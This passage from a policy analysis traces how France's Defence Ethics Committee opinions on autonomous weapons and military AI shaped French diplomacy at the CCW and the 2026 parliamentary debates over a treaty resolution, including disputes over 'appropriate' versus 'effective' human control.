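| Human command | 8: Base human decisions on the context and the command's assessment of the situation. 9: Decide at the right level and report upwards. | 6: Let commanders adjust the level of automation. 9: Define chains of responsibility. 10: Define individual responsibilities, from manufacturers to decision-makers. |
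| Training | None | 4: Teach security risks. 7: Teach soldiers to recognise when AI is failing. 8: Preserve the skills to fight without AI. |
| Long-term effects | None | 11: Encourage feedback from operators. 12: Study effects on organisations and human relationships. |

The first four principles concern war and law in general and would read much the same without AI. The recommendations and the text around them are more specific. The Committee lists eleven families of use, from pilot training to cybersecurity. One example is DeMAIA, which helps crews of Griffon armoured vehicles keep watch through six cameras. It detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away and marks them with a red rectangle. DeMAIA is clearly decision support, but other entries on the list range from "targeting support" to "targeting", and from support for combat decisions to the decisions themselves. The Committee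 does not say which of these uses it would accept.

The Committee holds that evaluating risks, and accepting or refusing them, must remain human prerogatives. The right level of human control depends on fatigue, stress and skill, on the system's transparency, and on how complex and fast-moving the surroundings are. Commanders should therefore be able to raise or lower the automation of certain functions, and it must be possible to automate some tasks in saturation attacks or high-intensity combat. This is realistic, but the Committee sets no limit on how far commanders can raise automation.

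For urgent decisions, the Committee wants decision support tools robust enough to propose reliable "instinctive solutions" to commanders suffering cognitive overload. But an overloaded commander is less able to notice when a proposal is wrong. The Committee relies on training to prevent this, and asks that soldiers learn to detect when an AI function is degraded, corrupted or insufficient and they need to "reprendre la main" (take back control).

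The Committee is firmer on disagreement between human and machine. It says that operators and commanders must keep the right to decide differently from the system, and that others must accept their doubts as legitimate even if these come from intuition. A commander in doubt should check whenever possible. This goes further than the 2022 recommendation on human error, but the Committee still does not say how the forces would protect someone who overruled the system when it was right.

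Legal review also becomes broader. The Committee now considers a full review important whenever AI is developed for or integrated into a system the armed forces use, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. On a plain reading, this would include the unconnected targeting program that could go unreviewed under the 2022 rule. But in its numbered recommendation, the Committee asks only for "appropriate methods", so the ministry could follow the recommendation without adopting the wider rule.

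The Committee presents its AI opinion as a continuation of its earlier work. It cites the 2021 paragraphs on legal review and repeats the language of P2 on human responsibility almost exactly, but now names data annotators and programmers among those whose responsibilities need defining. The opinion mentions autonomous weapons mainly to distinguish them from military AI in general, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the 2021 refusal of LAWS.

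The Committee's tone changed more clearly on research. In 2021 it wanted strict rules for it, but in 2025 it wanted research programmes to remain open, without prohibitions, so that France would know what an enemy could use. In the English version of the fifth principle, research "must be conducted in a fully responsible manner". The French wording is closer to saying that researchers must be able to do this work, and do it responsibly, which makes the principle partly a permission.

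### Has the Committee updated the 2021 opinion?

In guideline G1, the Committee asks for regular updates. None of the opinions that Pêcheur listed for the Assemblée nationale in December 2025 revises the 2021 opinion, and the latest one listed was the AI opinion. No revision or further AI opinion appears to have followed by December 2026. The École de guerre économique, a French business school, still treated the 2021 text as the basis of the French position in a report written before the CCW's November 2026 deadline.

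The case for updating the 2021 opinion is fairly strong. It predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, which the Committee cites in 2025 as evidence of how rapidly the conduct of operations is changing. The AI opinion updates the advice on legal review and decision support, but it does not revisit the definitions of LAWS and PALWS, the conditions for learning during a mission, or what a commander needs to validate a new framework.

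The next opinion, on high-intensity warfare, would be an obvious place to address that last question, because commanders in such a war would have the least time to consider a drone's request. Pêcheur told the Assemblée nationale that respecting the law of armed conflict would be a major challenge in fast, highly lethal fighting against enemies who respect nothing.

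## How far has French policy followed the Committee?

Within five months of the Committee's 2021 opinion, France presented the opinion's distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva. French deputies were still arguing about that distinction in 2026. There is much less public evidence that the 25 guidelines have changed how French forces buy, test or use weapons.

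### What was new in the advice

France already had a policy of refusing LAWS in 2019, and its diplomats had told the other CCW states that only fully autonomous systems should count as LAWS. The Committee added the PALWS category and the conditions for using such weapons.

In 2021 the ministry promised to study the opinion, but not to follow it. It is unclear whether Parly or any later minister formally adopted the text, and in July 2026 deputies described the Committee's authority differently. Pribetich, a Socialist, said that the government had built its doctrine on the 2021 opinion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026). Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues wrote in *Amendement N° AE1* (2026) that the 2025 opinion on AI was not officially the government's view, although the Committee had prepared it in consultation with the government.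 Both accounts may be right, since a government can base its doctrine on advice without formally adopting it.

### The two-part approach in Geneva

The clearest sign of the Committee's influence is *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development*, a working paper that French diplomats submitted to the CCW's expert group on 27 September 2021. They wrote that their guidance on safeguards built on the Committee's recommendations and earlier French papers. Their definition of partially autonomous weapons follows the Committee's very closely and lists the same critical functions.

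Under the proposal, states would commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France considers contrary to the eleven guiding principles of 2019. They would also adopt national policies to regulate partially autonomous lethal weapons, which France thinks could bring important operational benefits. The proposal would not cover remotely piloted, automated or non-lethal systems, or weapons whose only autonomous functions are low-level ones, such as holding altitude.

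The diplomats slightly changed the definition of LAWS. Their paper covers weapons that act without any human supervision or link to a chain of command, either by setting their own objectives or by changing their programme or mission framework without human validation. The mention of objectives recalls Parly's 2019 warning about weapons that assign themselves new missions. The commitment does not mention exports, which the Committee had also wanted France to refuse.

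Most of the Committee's safeguards reappear in a more general form.

| Subject | The Committee's guidelines | France's 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | A complete review whenever developers build decision-making autonomy into a lethal weapon | Reviews throughout the weapon's life, with appropriate methods |
| Testing | A clear process for critical functions, and qualifications that allow investigation after an incident | Strict qualification, verification and validation throughout the weapon's life |
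| Command | An alert and explicit validation before any new framework | A chain of responsibility and command; humans define and validate the framework |
| Learning during a mission | Clear conditions, with a preference for off-line learning | No provision |
| Intervention | Mechanisms that keep humans in control, including emergency deactivation if necessary | "Sufficient" human control during development, deployment and use |
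| Training | Everyone from recruits to theatre commanders | All personnel involved in using the weapon |

Some loss of detail is normal in a text that every CCW state would have to accept. A more important limitation is that each state would write its own rules for partially autonomous weapons. The paper provides for no inspections and sets no common maximum for the area or time in which a weapon may fire by itself.

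France also wanted humans always to make "critical decisions over the use of force", although its definition lets commanders assign engagement to the weapon. These positions are compatible only if the critical decisions are about the mission and its limits, not about each shot.

In 2021, France wrote only of a "normative and operational framework", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. By 2026, Pribetich counted France among the European states that had supported a legally binding instrument. Constance Le Grip, a deputy in President Macron's parliamentary group, also supported one, but wanted states to negotiate it within the CCW.

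France had meanwhile used its own AI summit to gather support for human control. In Paris on 11 February 2025, 27 states signed a declaration pledging not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. This pledge is close to the Committee's refusal of LAWS and has a similarly narrow scope.

### Is anyone applying the guidelines?

The ministry has reorganised itself around military AI. On 1 May 2024 it created a dedicated agency, AMIAD (Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense). *Guerre des drones*, the defence site Theatrum Belli's summary of a Senate report, reports that the Asgard supercomputer entered service in September 2025 and that France plans a robotic combat unit, Pendragon, by 2027. According to the summary, France already uses PALWS under human control.

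None of this shows that anyone is following the guidelines. A new agency may help engineers produce more software without helping them test it properly. Better evidence would be a map of responsibilities for Pendragon's robots, or a published procedure for qualifying their critical functions.

Le Grip, a deputy who defended French policy in 2026, argued in a written note that France already had a structured doctrine, which the Committee's two opinions had "formalised". But those opinions are advice, and in two committee debates on autonomous weapons that summer, nobody cited a ministerial directive or procurement rule that puts the guidelines into force. This does not show that the ministry has ignored the Committee, because it may have unpublished internal instructions, but outsiders cannot check.

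The senators worried that France was moving too slowly. They complained that the military budget law for 2024–2030 gave drones only 1.25% of its funds, or 1.92% after an update, and that the forces had used just 28% of the planned money. They contrasted this with Ukraine, where drones reportedly cause 80% of Russian losses. Such pressure gives the ministry a strong reason to buy quickly, and the Committee's more demanding tests would take time.

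### The 2026 resolution

On 5 May 2026, Pribetich and other Socialists tabled a resolution in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They used the definition from the CCW's expert group, which describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. The definition does not mention weapons that rewrite their own rules, and many PALWS would meet it.

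The National Assembly's European affairs committee examined the text on 17 June. It first adopted Pribetich's amendment 14, which added the 2021 opinion to the documents the resolution cites. In his written reasons, Pribetich called the opinion the basis of current French doctrine on LAWS.

Le Grip then proposed amendment 1, which wrote the Committee's distinction into the definition by excluding systems with autonomous functions under human control and stating that their regulated use remained possible. She argued that the original wording was broad enough to include semi-autonomous systems already in service or in development, such as missile defences and targeting aids. Pribetich agreed that one should not be naive about such weapons, and the committee adopted the amendment. Targeting aids fit the 2021 opinion poorly as an example, because the Committee had excluded decision support from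 that opinion.

The deputies disagreed more sharply over amendment 2, in which Le Grip proposed replacing "effective" human control with "appropriate" control. She said France had defended the term "appropriate" in Geneva for years. Under the French approach, the amount and timing of control depend on the weapon, the mission and the circumstances. Checking data, evaluating the system and setting limits of time and space all count as control, so more control before a mission can justify more autonomy during it. Le Grip feared that "effective" would imply direct and continuous human intervention.

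Pribetich thought that "appropriate" control would mean partly losing control of the weapon. He considered control effective when people understand the system well enough to detect its errors, have the time and means to intervene, and can change or stop what it does. The committee rejected the amendment. It had thus accepted the Defence Ethics Committee's two categories but refused the term French diplomats use for the human control that separates them.

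They also rejected Le Grip's amendment 3, which would have said that regulation should apply to uses and not to research. She relied on the Committee's 2025 opinion. Pribetich replied that if laboratories are given the goal of developing autonomous systems, they will end up making killer robots. The 2021 opinion, which set strict rules for research on autonomy, would have given him some support.

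Finally, the deputies asked the government to clarify its position on autonomy in lethal weapons publicly and transparently. They had good reason to ask, because they disagreed about what French doctrine was. Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said that the doctrine guaranteed a "human in the loop" for every French weapon. Pribetich's report describes it similarly, whereas Le Grip described a doctrine in which much of the control could come before the mission. Her account is the closest to what the Committee wrote. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), in its version of 17 June, contains both the request for clarification and the definition with the exception for PALWS.

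The foreign affairs committee took up the text on 15 July. In *Amendement N° AE9*, Lecoq (2026) had proposed deleting the exception for PALWS, which was the strongest direct challenge to the Committee's distinction. He argued that the distinction risked causing confusion and was no longer central to the Geneva talks, because it was missing from the expert group's working draft, the "rolling text" of 5 June 2026. Lecoq was absent and nobody moved his amendment, so the deputies never voted on it.

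They did discuss whether the Committee had softened its position. Saintoul wanted to amend the resolution to cite the 2025 opinion on AI because it recommends adjusting the degree of automation to circumstances. He saw this as a problematic change from 2021. He was right that this flexibility could let weapons act with very little supervision, but wrong that the Committee had excluded autonomy, since it accepted PALWS in 2021. Pribetich saw the 2025 opinion as a continuation of the 2021 one and supported the amendment, which passed. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green, also thought French doctrine was unclear where commanders can vary the degree of automation.

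The committee added a reference to the Paris declaration, replaced an older version of the rolling text with the June 2026 version, and put the word "lethal" into the title. Pribetich (2026) explained in *Amendement N° AE20* that without that word the title might have included non-lethal and support equipment. The amended resolution passed with every vote cast in favour, although the minutes list only twelve committee members as present.

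The exception for PALWS apparently survived. Alain David, who chaired the meeting, said the text would become final unless someone requested a plenary debate within fifteen clear days of its publication. It is unclear whether anyone did. Pribetich himself pointed out that even a final resolution would only indicate to the government what deputies want.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, as the expert group's mandate was running out. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The delegates were due to finish on Friday 20 November but continued through the night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status open.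 They gave themselves two years, according to Kommersant's *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений* (2026).

More than 100 states wanted new law, but the CCW requires all 128 parties to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*'s reporting, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. France was not among them. It is unclear what it asked for during the week, but supporting a mandate to negotiate within the CCW would have fitted the position Le Grip described in June.

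The two-part structure that France proposed in 2021 may still shape the next stage. The conference's chair said the coming work would establish which weapons IHL requires states to prohibit and which they may regulate, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But the ICRC also proposed combining bans with regulation in 2021, with a much broader ban. The structure is therefore weak evidence that France's line between prohibited and regulated weapons has won support, especially if Lecoq was right about the June text.

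The outcome also revived a disagreement from the summer over where to negotiate. Le Grip had opposed a separate conference of like-minded states, because a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the states that matter most. Saintoul called it hypocritical to keep the issue in the CCW when everyone knew that Russia would refuse any progress there. Pribetich did not want to abandon the CCW, but thought that willing states should also move ahead outside it. The November result considerably weakens the case for waiting, although a treaty without Russia or the United States would still not restrict their weapons.

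### A precise ban or a shield?

Supporters of the Committee's distinction say that it lets states know exactly what they would be giving up. This is a real advantage. Yann Hwang, who formerly represented France in the expert group, told Pribetich that technical definitions of autonomy had been an obstacle in the talks. A treaty banning every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself could also ban the guns that protect ships from missiles, which few navies would give up.

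Critics worry that the distinction mainly protects the weapons that armies want. This criticism applies only partly to the 2021 French proposal, which keeps PALWS within the framework and asks each state to regulate them. It applies more strongly to the 2026 resolution, which excludes PALWS from the definition of autonomous weapons. The resolution calls for both prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons, so, read literally, it exempts PALWS from both. The Committee had asked only that a refusal of LAWS should not extend to PALWS. Le Grip said that her amendment did not reduce the text's ambition, but its wording appears to do so.

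The scope of the exception also depends on what "under human control" means. Suppose a drone strikes without further approval, but within limits its commander set. Those limits and prior testing might be enough under the French idea of appropriate control. Under Pribetich's idea of effective control, somebody would also need the time and means to stop the drone, so it might lose its exemption if its radio link failed.

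A narrow ban also has political appeal. Vincent Ledoux, another deputy from Macron's group, worried in July that an ambitious treaty would gather only states that were already convinced. By that reasoning, a ban limited to weapons nobody has should be easier for military powers to accept. The November conference did not test the French wording directly, but Russia blocked the talks by refusing to negotiate at all, whatever the eventual scope. France's narrow definition may still help to persuade more hesitant states.
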